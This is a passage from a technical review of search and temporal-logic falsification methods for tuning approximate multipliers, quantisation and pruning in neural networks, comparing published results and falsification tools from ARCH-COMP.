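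The designer would then have to score each run before averaging. Suppose two runs produce drops of (9, 1) and (1, 9) on two batches, and the requirement is always (d ≤ 5). Each run scores −4, so the expected robustness is −4. Averaging the drops first gives (5, 5), which scores 0 even though both runs failed.

Energy savings can also cause the search to get stuck. For a fixed network, ERGMC can minimise the objective from the previous section (minus the energy gain for a passing network, minus the accuracy score for a failing one). With β = 0.2, it would accept a move from a configuration that saves 25% to one that saves 10% with probability exp(−3), or about 5%.

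The same cost works badly when averaged. A configuration that saves 30% of the energy but misses the accuracy requirement by 1 point in 10% of its runs has an average cost of 0.9 × (−30) + 0.1 × 1 = −26.9, so the search would prefer it to one that saves 25% and never fails. A designer whose hardware behaves randomly should instead maximise the energy gain subject to a limit on the failure rate or on the tail of the accuracy scores.

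### What 50 to 100 runs can guarantee

If the runs are random, the 2009 formula requires about 104 runs for each configuration, even with the loose values ε = 0.1, α = 0.1 and σ = 0.9. A budget of 100 runs would therefore run out before the program finished scoring its starting configuration.

A deterministic network needs only one run per configuration, because J is then only an exponent in the acceptance rule. With 100 runs, however, the walk has only about 100 steps in which to settle. In the two-variable experiment with J = 100, Lecchini-Visintini and colleagues estimated that the bound on the distance from the long-run distribution is multiplied by 1 − 1/1475 at each step. The bound is 0.93 after 100 steps, so the guaranteed confidence is at most 7%. Reaching a bound of 0.05 takes about 4,400 steps. They found this bound conservative, and the walk might settle faster with a better proposal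 scheme, but the guarantee would apply to a network only if someone proved how fast the walk settles.

Random sampling gives a stronger formal guarantee than the guided search for this number of runs. If the program picks N configurations independently and uniformly, the chance that none of them is among the best fraction α of the search space is (1 − α)^N. The designer can therefore be 95% confident that the best configuration found is in the top 6% after 50 runs, or the top 3% after 100. The guarantee requires no settling time and no assumptions about the network, although the guided search may well find a better configuration in practice.

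When the runs are random, even this simple method needs many of them. Lecchini-Visintini and colleagues give the sample sizes for a version by Vidyasagar, which tests every configuration on the same set of random draws. To find a configuration in the top 3%, with a tolerance of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale and 95% confidence, it needs 122 configurations and 460 draws, or about 56,000 runs.

A configuration in the top 3% may also be far from the best. The 20-layer network with separate bit widths has about 10^36 configurations, so 3 × 10^34 of them could still be better. If the program picks the multiplier's three mode shares uniformly at random in each of 20 equally large layers, high and low shares largely cancel across the layers, and M2 handles between 23% and 44% of all multiplications in about 95% of configurations. If the best configuration uses M2 for 60%, random sampling will almost never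 get close to it.

The 2009 definition of "nearly optimal" has the same gap. Lecchini-Visintini and colleagues illustrate it with a function that equals 1 on a fraction α of the space and 0 elsewhere. Every setting then counts as nearly optimal, including those that score 0, because only a fraction α of the space scores higher.

If the score never changes faster than a known rate, an answer that is good by volume also has a score close to the best possible one, but α must shrink exponentially with the number of variables. For example, if the fastest allowed change multiplied by the radius of the search space is 1, then α must be 10^−40 for ε = 0.1 and 40 variables.

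A network's accuracy score doesn't meet that assumption. As a mode share changes gradually, the score stays constant until the network misclassifies an image it had classified correctly, and then it jumps. A designer could make the jumps smaller by using more test images, but each run would take longer, so fewer steps would fit in the same computing time.

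## Results on approximate hardware and compressed networks

The theoretical guarantees are weak for 50 or 100 tests, so the case for the method depends on the configurations its searches have found. The main results date from 2022, for approximate multipliers, and 2023, for pruning and quantisation. Both studies used image classifiers built from convolution layers, which slide small grids of weights across a picture. Much compression research has since moved to language models, so the savings below are for an earlier generation of networks.

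### Two numbers per layer

In the 2022 study, Spantidi and colleagues used the optimiser to set the shares of each layer's multiplications that run in the crude mode M2 and in the milder M1. The rest are exact.

The program then chooses how to perform each multiplication based on the value of its weight. It assigns M2 to a range of values around the layer's median weight and M1 to a band on either side, and keeps multiplications by the outlying weights exact. In a layer with a median of 128, for example, M2 might handle weights from 122 to 134 and M1 those from 112 to 121 and from 135 to 144. The weights in most layers cluster around a central value, so even a narrow range covers many multiplications.

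Four comparators check each weight against the ends of the ranges, and a few logic gates turn the result into a signal that selects the mode. *Weight-Oriented Approximation for Energy-Efficient Neural Network Inference Accelerators* (Tasoulas, Zervakis and colleagues, 2020) introduced the multiplier used in most of the experiments and reported that this circuitry adds less than 3% to the chip's area.

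The ranges keep the search small but also restrict it. The optimiser can't approximate a layer's outlying weights while keeping the central ones exact, even if that would reduce accuracy less. Weights with the same value must also share a mode. If 6% of a layer's weights equal 128, M2's share jumps from 0 to 6% when its range first includes that value, so the program can't match a proposed share of 3%.

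The falsification toolbox S-TaLiRo normally varies an input over time, such as a throttle schedule described by a few control points. Spantidi and colleagues gave it one control point per convolution layer, using the layers in place of points in time. They replaced the exact multiplications in those layers with simulated approximate ones in TensorFlow. Each run returned a list of accuracy drops, which the toolbox scored.

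The energy figures also come from simulation. The group designed the multiply-and-add circuits for a 7-nanometre manufacturing process and estimated their power use from a million random inputs. Real weights and activations are not random, so the true figures may differ somewhat. The savings cover only the arithmetic circuits, so if arithmetic accounted for half of a chip's energy, a 20% saving would reduce the total by 10%.

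### From test 5 to test 50

Between tests 5 and 20 of the GoogLeNet search described earlier, M2's share of the weights fell from 84% to 21%, while M1's rose from 12% to 49% and exact multiplication's from 4% to 30%. By test 50, the configuration met the whole requirement.

Spantidi and colleagues attribute the improvement to greater use of M1. But the use of exact multiplication also rose, by 26 points, so the search also traded away energy savings to regain accuracy.

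Independent random choices in each layer would rarely produce the 84%. The search had probably moved towards more approximate arithmetic and then back, which suggests that the scores guided it. Three snapshots of one run can't show whether the search reached a good configuration faster than a simpler procedure would have.

### Passing all the queries

The full experiment used seven networks (GoogLeNet, MobileNetV2, ShuffleNet and four sizes of ResNet) on three sets of small images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs in 43 classes. Four other networks (InceptionV3, MobileNet, NasNet and VGG16) classified ImageNet pictures. Each of the 25 combinations of network and dataset was tested on the seven queries Q1 to Q7 with average limits of 0.5, 1 and 2 points, which makes 525 requirements. Spantidi and colleagues report that their method met all of them.

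Passing all 525 matters only together with the energy saved, because on a multiplier with an exact mode, a configuration that never approximates anything passes them all and saves no energy.

The searches used 25% of each dataset, and the paper doesn't state whether the final configurations were tested on the rest. It is also inconsistent about the test budget. One passage gives 100 tests for the results in general, and another gives 50 for the three small-image datasets and 100 for ImageNet.

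### LVRM and ALWANN

The first competing method was LVRM (low-variance reconfigurable multiplier), a name that covers both the three-mode circuit and a four-step procedure for using it. The procedure finds layers that tolerate errors well and assigns all their weights to M2. In the remaining layers, it assigns ranges of weights around zero to M2, then M1, then exact multiplication, with much manual tuning. Tasoulas and colleagues reported an average energy saving of 17.8% with an accuracy loss of 0.5%.

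The second was ALWANN, which gives each layer a single fixed multiplier. Mrazek and colleagues had used it to save 30% of the multiplication energy in the convolution layers of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, while losing 0.6 points of accuracy.

Spantidi and colleagues ran both procedures with the three average limits, then checked the resulting networks against all seven queries. The table shows how many of the 21 combinations of network and small-image dataset passed for at least one average limit.

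| Query | LVRM | ALWANN |
|---|---|---|
| Q7: average limit only | 21 | 21 |
| Q6: also 80% of batches within 5 points and all within 15 | 2 | 3 |
| Q3: also 80% of batches within 3 points and all within 15 | 1 | 2 |

Whenever a network passed a query at some average limits but not others, it passed at 2 points and failed at 0.5. This is odd, because a tighter average limit calls for less approximate arithmetic, which should make the batch limits easier to meet.

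The failures don't fit the printed formulas either. With ALWANN, MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 met an average limit of 0.5 points and the hard limit of 15, but failed to keep 60% of batches within 5 points. Of 100 batches, at least 41 therefore lost 6 points or more, which adds up to at least 246 points. To bring the average down to 0.5, the other 59 batches must have gained at least 196 points, an average of more than three images each. A good CIFAR-10 classifier gets fewer than ten images in a hundred wrong to begin with, so it is hard to believe that arithmetic errors corrected that many.

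Both oddities would make sense if the program counted only the batches that lost accuracy, as the paper's English wording suggests. A configuration that approximates less might have ten such batches, five of them bad, and fail. One that approximates more might add twenty batches that lose one point each, which lowers the share of bad batches, and pass. If this explanation is right, the 525 passes are still valid, because a network that meets the requirement as worded also meets the formula. But LVRM and ALWANN would probably pass many more queries under the formulas as printed.

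Neither competing method was designed for batch limits, so their failures are weak evidence of how well they could have met them. ALWANN returns a set of networks with different trade-offs between accuracy and energy, although Spantidi and colleagues describe its output as a single final mapping. A designer could check every network in the set against the batch limits and keep the best one that passes. That experiment would show whether batch limits require a new search or whether filtering the results of an existing one is enough.

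### Where the extra savings came from

In some cases the new method more than doubled the energy savings of competing methods. Its advantage over LVRM was smallest on CIFAR-10 and largest on ImageNet. Doubling the savings can reduce energy use by much less than half. If LVRM saved 15% and the new method 30%, the arithmetic would use 70 units of energy instead of 85, or about 18% less.

Q7 gives the fairest comparison with LVRM because both procedures use the same multiplier and aim for the same average limit. Spantidi and colleagues argue that LVRM assigns whole layers to M2 too early. On ResNet20 with CIFAR-10 and a limit of 0.5 points, LVRM put 76% of multiplications on M2, 2% on M1 and 22% on exact arithmetic. They expected moderate errors in many layers to save more energy than large errors in a few, since energy savings grow more slowly than errors. Their configuration for a 1-point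 limit used M1 the most and left only 20% of multiplications exact, compared with 35% for LVRM.

That last figure is strange, because LVRM needed only 22% exact arithmetic under the stricter limit. A configuration that loses at most 0.5 points also meets a 1-point limit, so a designer could have reused it. Perhaps the two figures are different averages, one over all multiplications and the other over layers. Otherwise, the new method was compared with a poor result that LVRM could have improved on.

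Spantidi and colleagues took the multipliers that ALWANN had selected but assigned them weight by weight, while ALWANN is limited to one multiplier per layer. Some of the extra saving over ALWANN must come from this finer assignment, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of a better search.

A search for one query was 45% faster on average than LVRM's four steps. This figure depends on the number of tests chosen in advance for the new search, whereas LVRM needs at least one run per convolution layer. It also covers only one query, and running a separate 50-test search for each of a small network's 21 requirements takes 1,050 tests. The group left its own 2021 method out of the evaluation because that method had taken more than a day on VGG16 with ImageNet.

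### Bit widths and pruning ratios

In their 2023 study, Spantidi and Anagnostopoulos replaced the approximate multipliers with three settings per layer: weight bit width, activation bit width and pruning ratio. They pruned whole filters (small grids of weights), quantised without retraining, and used the Nelder–Mead optimiser instead of ERGMC, with 100 tests per search. The networks classified ImageNet pictures in batches of 16, and the energy figures are for a chip based on Eyeriss, a research accelerator.

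The relaxed (E2), medium (E1) and strict (E3) queries require 60%, 70% and 80% of batches, respectively, to have no net loss, and they also impose the hard limits given earlier. The table gives the energy savings relative to the 8-bit network for an average limit of 1 point.

| Network | Relaxed | Medium | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 27.41% | 21.65% | 18.85% |
| ResNet-50 | 18% | 15.5% | 11.77% |
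| VGG-11 | 13.87% | 10.72% | 8.08% |
| VGG-16 | 36.86% | 33.03% | 21.38% |
| AlexNet | 16.32% | 15.51% | 9.44% |
| MobileNetV2 | 14.45% | 11.2% | 6.74% |
| SqueezeNet | 10.61% | 9.85% | 6.54% |
| Average | 19.65% | 16.78% | 11.83% |

At this average limit, only VGG-16 reaches the "over 30%" savings stated in the abstract. The savings are still respectable for networks that were already 8-bit and were not retrained, particularly MobileNetV2 and SqueezeNet, which were designed to be small.

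Tightening the batch limits from relaxed to strict reduces the average saving by about 40%. The paper doesn't report results for a query with only an average limit, so we don't know how much the batch limits reduce the saving in total. They do seem to have an effect, since the average accuracy drop across the seven networks was 0.89 points with the relaxed query and 0.65 with the strict one, although both allowed 1 point. Either the batch limits stopped the search before the drop reached 1 point, or 100 tests weren't enough to reach it.

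The results include only the average drop and the energy saving, so readers can't check the worst batch. This is unfortunate because the hard limit, as printed, doesn't restrict losses.

Spantidi and Anagnostopoulos also tried BitFusion, an accelerator that supports only 2, 4 and 8 bits, by rounding the optimiser's choices to the nearest available width. The average saving for the medium query fell from 16.78% to 12.54%. Most layers ended up with 4 or 8 bits because 2 bits reduced accuracy too much.

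### Three modes for one network

The three stored configurations that a user can switch between also came from the medium query. On Eyeriss, average savings were 12.83% for high performance (an average limit of 0.5 points), 16.78% for standard (1 point) and 26.8% for power saving (2 points).

Moving to a looser mode helped some networks much more than others. The power-saving mode raised VGG-11's saving from 10.72% to 36.23%, but VGG-16's only from 33.03% to 34.36%. The two networks have similar designs, so chance in a 100-test search may explain part of the difference. The paper gives a single figure for each case, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if each search were repeated from several random starts.

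In the run-time demonstration, ResNet-18 switched modes every 400 batches and ran the last 724 in high-performance mode. This saved 23.3% of the energy and lowered accuracy by 0.67 points on average. Standard mode alone saved 21.65% and lost 0.89 points, so mixing modes looks better on both measures. Spantidi and Anagnostopoulos conclude that combinations can outperform the original modes.

However, the accuracy figures for the demonstration disagree with those in the main results, even though the energy savings are identical.

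| ResNet-18 mode | Energy saving | Drop in the demonstration | Drop in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| High performance | 13.7% | 0.48 points | 0.24 points |
| Standard | 21.65% | 0.89 points | 0.56 points |
| Power saving | 38.38% | 1.08 points | 1.97 points |

A device that uses power saving for 32% of batches and high performance for the rest saves about as much energy as standard mode. By the demonstration's figures, this mixture loses 0.67 points of accuracy, which is less than standard mode loses, but by the main results it loses 0.79 points, which is more. The demonstration plots a running average, so its figures may be averages of that curve, which would give the early batches extra weight.

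Switching between modes can also break the accuracy requirement. A hard limit still holds, because every batch is within it in every mode, but the soft limit might not. Each mode may lose accuracy on up to 30% of batches. If those batches are different for each of the three modes, a timetable that uses each mode on the batches where it does badly could lose accuracy on up to 90% of them all.

Language-model researchers have since also studied how to vary compression on the device. *UniQL* compresses a model once, then lets the device adjust the pruning rate as its memory and workload change. This gives finer control than three stored configurations, but *UniQL* doesn't use temporal logic to set accuracy limits.

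### HAQ and ANNC

Spantidi and Anagnostopoulos compared their method with two others. HAQ (hardware-aware automated quantisation) uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, to choose a bit width for each layer. ANNC (automatic neural network compression) chooses bit widths and pruning ratios together. Both rely on retraining to recover lost accuracy, and without retraining neither could keep the accuracy drop below 15 points.

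Because full retraining is slow, Spantidi and Anagnostopoulos gave both methods only part of it. ANNC, for example, needed more than two days to fully retrain AlexNet on a server with two graphics processors.

| Method | Average energy saving | Range of accuracy drops (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HAQ, partly retrained | 30% | 4.85 to 8.76 |
| ANNC, partly retrained | 22.5% | 4.2 to 6.81 |
| 2023 method, standard mode | 16.78% | 0.56 to 0.95 |
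| 2023 method, power saving | 26.8% | 1.15 to 1.97 |

This comparison is useful to a designer who has no training data or very little time, because it shows that the two rival methods are poor choices without full retraining. It doesn't show how much energy they would save within a 1-point limit after full retraining, which a designer with the data and two spare days would want to know. It also doesn't show whether HAQ or the 2023 method is better in general, since HAQ saves more energy but loses far more accuracy.

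Avoiding retraining no longer sets a method apart much, so a comparison today would need to include other methods that work without it. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats quantising a trained model as one of the standard options for language models, and describes the loss in performance from quantisation as modest.

### The missing random search

Neither study ran random search on the same queries with the same number of tests, so we can't tell how much the optimiser contributed. This control would have taken little extra work, because the software already generates random configurations to start each search and could have scored 100 of them.

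Random search may well do badly here. Random bit widths from 1 to 8 and random pruning ratios up to 0.9 will usually ruin a network, so 100 random configurations might not include one that passes. That result would show that guidance helps. In the transmission experiments described earlier, guidance made a large difference when violations were rare but none when they were common.

An even simpler control would use the same settings in every layer. For the three-mode multiplier, varying the shares in steps of 10 percentage points gives 66 combinations, which fits within a budget of 100. If the best savings from this grid were close to those reported, adjusting each layer separately would be adding little. If they were far lower, that would be good evidence for searching layer by layer, though not for ERGMC in particular.

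### Language models

Few researchers seem to have extended the method. The closest successor is TOGGLE, in which Khalil and Hoque compress the transformer language models GPT-2, DeepSeek-V2 7B, LLaMA 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The signal runs over a text, one word or piece of a word at a time, instead of over batches of images.

At every step, the compressed model must stay close to the original in four ways. Their next-word predictions can differ by at most 0.25 on a standard measure. Their attention patterns, which determine how strongly each word draws on the others, must have a similarity of at least 0.7, and so must their internal summaries of the text. The compressed model must also give the correct word at least 70% of the probability that the original gives it.

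Khalil and Hoque cite the 2023 study as the inspiration for preserving about 70% of the original behaviour. In that study, 70% was a share of batches, but here it is a degree of similarity that must hold at every step. All four formulas are plain "always" requirements, so shuffling the recorded values would still not change the verdict.

Each part of each layer has 15 possible bit widths and six pruning ratios, or 90 combinations. The optimiser tried 200 configurations per model, and the four searches took about 360 hours of graphics-processor time in total. Khalil and Hoque then picked three modes that preserved, on average, about 99%, 95% and 85% of the original behaviour. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B, which had the largest savings.

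| Mode | Average bit width | Weights pruned | Reduction in size | Reduction in estimated computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 13 | 15% | 21.9% | 1.3 times |
| Optimal | 8 | 20% | 53.1% | 2.3 times |
| Relaxed | 7 | 40% | 68.8% | 3.3 times |

The baseline is a 16-bit model, so storing every weight in 8 bits would halve its size, and 4 bits would reduce it by 75%. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) lists 8, 4 and even 2 bits as common choices. By that standard, the relaxed mode's 68.8% reduction is unremarkable. A plain 4-bit model might fail one of the four requirements, which would justify the extra effort, but Khalil and Hoque don't test one. They also report no results for a rival compression method or random search, so the gap in the two earlier studies remains.

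Their plots show again that a good average can hide a poor result on a single prompt. An unaltered model would have a smallest margin of 0.25. Even the strict mode, which preserves about 99% of the behaviour on average, has a smallest margin below 0.06, so it came close to breaking a requirement on at least one prompt.

The attention requirement affected the savings most. Relaxing its threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 raised Mistral's reduction in computing from 2.3 to 3.1 times, while tightening the threshold to 0.9 lowered the reduction to 1.5 times. Khalil and Hoque say each figure comes from the most efficient configuration that met the limits, but that can't be quite right, because the relaxed mode meets the original limits with a reduction of 3.3 times. The 2.3 figure matches the optimal mode's, so the test probably kept the 95% target as well.

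TOGGLE's computing figures are estimates based on bit widths and pruning ratios. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) warns that pruning ratios and weight counts reflect different resource demands, and that researchers need to measure response time and energy directly. It also notes that overall scores can hide failures on individual problems.

*Confidence over Time* (2026) also applies signal temporal logic to language models, to judge how far to trust a model's final answer, though this work does not involve compression. It records the model's confidence at each step of its reasoning and uses robustness values to measure how well the sequence fits a given pattern. Because reasoning steps have a real order, a formula can distinguish confidence that collapses near the end from an early doubt that the model resolves.

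## Other search algorithms and how they compare

The 2022 network study used ERGMC and the 2023 study used Nelder–Mead, and neither compared its optimiser with another. Researchers who test simulated cars, aircraft and controllers have made many such comparisons, so the best available evidence comes from their field.

### How each algorithm picks the next test

A toy problem with two layers shows how the algorithms differ. Let a and b be the percentages of multiplications that the first and second layers run in a crude multiplier mode. Suppose the energy gain is (a + b)/4 percent and the average accuracy drop is (3a + b)/100 points, so the first layer is three times as sensitive as the second. The drop may not exceed 1 point. As before, the optimiser minimises the negative of the energy gain for configurations that pass and the negative of the accuracy score for those that fail. The best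 choice is a = 0 and b = 100, which saves 25%, but the optimiser can find this only by testing configurations.

Uniform random search draws a and b independently between 0 and 100 and ignores all earlier results. One-sixth of the draws pass, and 1% both pass and save more than 20%.

Nelder–Mead keeps one more configuration than there are settings, so with two settings it keeps three, which form a triangle. At each step, it tries to replace the worst configuration.

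| (a, b) | Accuracy drop | Energy gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 20) | 0.5 | 7.5% | −7.5 |
| (20, 20) | 0.8 | 10% | −10 |
| (10, 40) | 0.7 | 12.5% | −12.5 |

The worst corner is (10, 20), and the midpoint of the other two is (15, 30). The algorithm reflects the worst corner through that midpoint and tests (20, 40), which loses exactly 1 point and saves 15%. Since this beats all three corners, the algorithm also tests the point twice as far from the midpoint, (25, 50). That point loses 1.25 points and fails, so the algorithm keeps (20, 40). The next step replaces (20, 20) in the same way and reaches (5, 80), which passes and saves 21.25%. When a reflection doesn't help, the algorithm tries a point closer in, and if that doesn't help either, it shrinks the triangle towards its best corner.

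The cross-entropy method keeps a probability distribution over configurations. It draws a group of configurations from the distribution, scores them, and shifts the distribution towards the best few, using only the ranking of the scores. For bit widths, each layer could start with a probability of 1/8 for each width from 1 to 8. If three of the best five configurations use 6 bits in the first layer, the probability of 6 bits there rises from 12.5% towards 60%.

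Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far, usually a Gaussian process, which predicts a cost for every untested configuration and attaches an uncertainty to it. Suppose the model assumes that costs vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 10, and that two configurations a distance r apart have a correlation of e^(−r²/800). After the same three starting tests, it makes these predictions:

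| Candidate | Predicted cost | Uncertainty | Prediction minus uncertainty | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 40) | −13.1 | 3.7 | −16.8 | −15 |
| (10, 60) | −7.6 | 7.4 | −15.0 | −17.5 |
| (60, 60) | −0.5 | 10.0 | −10.5 | 1.4 |

A common rule is to test the candidate with the lowest value in the fourth column, here (20, 40). The test returns −15, a little better than predicted, and the program updates the model. At the neighbouring configuration (20, 60), for example, the update lowers the predicted cost from −7.2 to −8.8 and the uncertainty from 8.0 to 7.4. A rule that subtracted twice the uncertainty would have picked (10, 60) instead, which has a lower true cost. Choosing how much to favour unexplored regions is a large part of tuning such a program.

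The Gaussian process is one kind of surrogate, a fast approximation of the real test. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) uses a decision tree instead. The program runs some random tests and grows a tree that splits the settings by yes/no questions, such as whether the throttle in the first interval is above 60. Each leaf's prediction is the average robustness value of the tests that reach it. The program picks a leaf with a negative prediction, or the leaf with the lowest prediction if none is negative. The answers that lead to this leaf define a box in the space of settings, and the program runs random tests inside the box. If it finds no violation, it adds the results to the data and grows a new tree.

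Other surrogates approximate the system itself. In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) learn equations for the system's dynamics, use them to compute an input that should violate the requirement, and test that input on the real system.

A large language model can also propose the tests. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a program that prompts a model with the formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent tests. For each test, the prompt includes the robustness value and the moment in the run that determined it. The model then generates one new test. In one example, an open-source model had to push a car's speed above 120 within 20 seconds. Its output included the reasoning that this needed full throttle and no brake, and the first test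 it generated succeeded.

### Results on simulated machines

The main comparison is ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify such systems. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight falsification tools with uniform random search. Each tool made ten attempts per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. The table shows six requirements from the part of the competition that fixed the format of the inputs. Each entry gives the number of successful attempts, with the average number of simulations they took in brackets. A dash means no result.

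| Requirement | Random | Annealing | Bayesian | Decision tree | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 5 (1,132) | – | 10 (1) |
| Car stays in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it | 10 (21) | 10 (86) | 10 (10) | 10 (78) | 10 (36) |
| If engine speed stays below 3,000, car stays below 50 for 8 seconds | 10 (472) | 9 (294) | 6 (782) | 10 (265) | 9 (317) |
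| Five cars in a row keep a spacing rule | 10 (37) | 10 (92) | 10 (32) | 10 (450) | 7 (251) |
| Fuel mixture settles after a sudden throttle change | 0 | 9 (242) | 10 (102) | 10 (33) | 10 (1) |
| Levitating magnet settles near each new target | 4 (358) | – | 0 | – | 10 (170) |

The organisers named no winner, because every tool did well on some requirements and badly on others. The tools also didn't compete on equal terms. The annealing tool, ATheNA, combines the robustness value with hints that engineers wrote after studying each model. The Bayesian tool had to share its 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for a model. The decision-tree tool is the one by Kundu and colleagues, who tuned the amount of training data for each problem by trial and error. (The organisers' checks confirmed only eight of its ten successes on the fuel mixture.)

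Even large gaps in the table can be due to chance. If two equally good tools each made 10 attempts and succeeded 16 times in total, a split as uneven as 10 to 6 would occur about 9% of the time.

The Bayesian tool samples 100 points before its model starts to guide the search. Its quick successes on the gear and spacing requirements, after 10 and 32 simulations, therefore came from the starting sample, not the model. The fuel-mixture result is much better evidence that the model helps. The tool typically found a violation after 101 or 102 simulations, almost as soon as the model started to guide the search, whereas random search found none in ten attempts of 1,500 simulations each.

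Kundu and colleagues also ran their own comparison on 37 problems, with ten attempts per problem and a limit of one hour each. The decision tree found violations in 33 problems, and a neural-network surrogate in 14. The neural-network version can't handle many of the requirements, so the gap overstates the tree's advantage. The tree also relies heavily on the random tests run first. On a fighter jet's ground-avoidance system, an attempt took 537 seconds on average, 470 of them spent generating the training data.

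Once the tree has found a good region, however, it needs few additional simulations to find more violations. On the same aircraft problem, it found one violation with 400 simulations and 50 violations with 500.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers* reports the strongest results for a small number of tests. Its program used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and made ten attempts at each of 21 requirements, with at most 100 simulations per attempt. The paper ranks tools by success rate, then by average number of simulations. The language model came first or tied for first on 14 requirements when compared with the 2025 competition's entrants, which had up to 1,500 simulations. On six of those 14, its first test succeeded in every attempt.

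The language model never found a violation on four requirements, including two about gears. Gears are whole numbers, so the robustness value has only a few possible levels, and most changes to the throttle don't affect it. On a stricter version of the magnet requirement in the table, the language model found a violation in one of ten attempts of up to 100 simulations each, while random search found one in every attempt, after 39 simulations on average.

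Meaningful names account for much of the program's success. Given inputs labelled only by number, a smaller model needed 25 simulations on average to break the 120 speed limit and failed in one of ten attempts. With the names and the formula added, it needed 1.4 simulations on average and had no failures. But on the spacing rule in the table, the same addition reduced the number of successful attempts from ten out of ten to five.

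Kötz and colleagues allowed only ten experiments per attempt. They found violations of two versions of the magnet requirement within four rounds every time, and of a third, more detailed requirement in six of ten attempts. Their program could change the magnet's target more freely than the competition tools could, which may have made violations easier to find.

A larger set of trials also used simulated annealing, but compared scores rather than algorithms. In *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic*, Koll, Rosulek and Abbas (2026) wanted a score that a testing company and a manufacturer could compute together without revealing the formula or the recorded signal to each other. They replaced some of the maximums in the standard score with averages, which need less computation under encryption. They ran annealing 100 times with each score on each of 12 problems, with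 three formulas each for a bicycle, a kite, a quadcopter and a fighter jet. The two scores' success rates didn't differ significantly on any problem.

The trials by Koll and colleagues don't prove that the two scores work equally well. With 100 attempts each and success rates around 70%, a gap of less than about 13 percentage points would usually go undetected. With ARCH-COMP's ten attempts per tool, only much larger gaps would be detectable. Koll and colleagues ran only annealing, so their trials also give no reason to prefer it to another algorithm.

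### Where random search keeps up

In the same fixed-format part of the 2026 competition, random search falsified 15 of 24 requirements in all ten attempts. The count excludes five artificial systems that a program generated to be hard to falsify. On nine of those 15 requirements, ATheNA needed more simulations on average than random search, despite the engineers' hints. This result matters for the network studies because ATheNA is the entrant closest to ERGMC.

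As in the tests of the 2013 falsifier, random search does well when violations are common. If a share p of all inputs violates the requirement, random search needs 1/p tests on average to find a violation. It took 21 tests for the gear requirement, so roughly 5% of inputs must violate that requirement. Annealing often makes small changes to its current input, so several tests in a row can explore the same unhelpful region. When one input in 20 is a violation, independent random draws will usually find one before annealing does.

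A misleading score can also cancel the benefit of guiding the search. To break the requirement that links engine speed and car speed, a drive has to keep the engine below 3,000 revolutions per minute while the car's speed exceeds 50. Because of the scale problem described earlier, a search may respond mainly to engine speed, and lowering engine speed tends to slow the car. ForeSee, a competition tool designed to handle the scale problem, broke this requirement in all ten attempts with 252 simulations on average, about half as many as random search. This result fits the explanation, although ForeSee differs from the other tools in several ways.

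The competition's large budget favours random search too. The table shows its chance of success for different shares of violating inputs.

| Share of inputs that violate | 100 tests | 1,500 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.2% | 18% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 14% |

Random search needed 472 tests on average to falsify the engine-speed requirement, which suggests that about 0.2% of random tests violate it. It succeeded in all ten attempts, but with the network studies' budget of 100 tests, it would have succeeded in only about two.

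ARCH-COMP also publishes direct estimates of these shares from a Bayesian program called Part-X, but some can't be right. For a rule that keeps a car in second gear, Part-X gives a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0, even though it found violations in all ten attempts. For a limit on the gap between two cars, the interval runs from 28% to 89%. If that were right, random search would need fewer than four tests on average to find a violation, but it needed 16. Khandait and colleagues chose not to analyse these estimates in depth.

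### What changes when the test is a neural network

None of these comparisons includes Nelder–Mead or cross-entropy, and none involves searching network settings for accuracy. The rest of this section is therefore inferred from how the algorithms work.

Competition tools stop at the first violation, so a tool that quickly finds a passing configuration may still be poor at improving on it. In the toy problem, random search takes an average of six tests to find a passing configuration and 100 to find one that also saves more than 20%.

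The number of settings matters most for Nelder–Mead. The standard version has to test n + 1 starting configurations for n settings before it can make its first move. With the 2023 study's three settings per layer, an 18-layer network has 54 settings, so the starting configurations would take 55 of the 100 tests. A 50-layer network has 150 settings and would need 151 starting tests, more than the 100 allowed. Unless Spantidi and Anagnostopoulos grouped the settings or modified the algorithm, their search on ResNet-50 would have ended before Nelder–Mead made its first move. The savings they measured would still be real, but the algorithm would have contributed little to them.

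Bayesian optimisation also scales poorly with the number of input parameters, as Kötz and colleagues note, because its model has to fit the objective function over a much larger space. A designer could reduce the number of settings to search by giving similar layers the same ones. Ten groups of layers with two settings per group would leave 20 unknowns. TOGGLE's searches used Bayesian optimisation, again with no comparison against other algorithms.

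Random search can work even with many settings. The spacing rule for five cars has 40 settings (20 throttle levels and 20 brake levels), and random search found a violation in 37 tests. Finding suitable bit widths at random can be harder. Suppose a 20-layer network passes only if every layer has at least 4 bits for its weights and 4 for its activations. A width drawn at random from 1 to 8 is large enough with probability 5/8, so all 40 are large enough with probability (5/8)^40, or about one in 150 million. Drawing widths only from 4 to 8 would remove this problem, so a fair test of random search needs a sensible range.

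Whole-number bit widths suit some algorithms better than others. When a Nelder–Mead triangle shrinks to less than one bit across, rounding can make all its corners the same network, and the search stalls. Cross-entropy can give each width its own probability, and a decision tree can split on whether a layer has more than 5 bits, so both should handle bit widths without rounding. Annealing can too, if each step raises or lowers a few widths by one bit.

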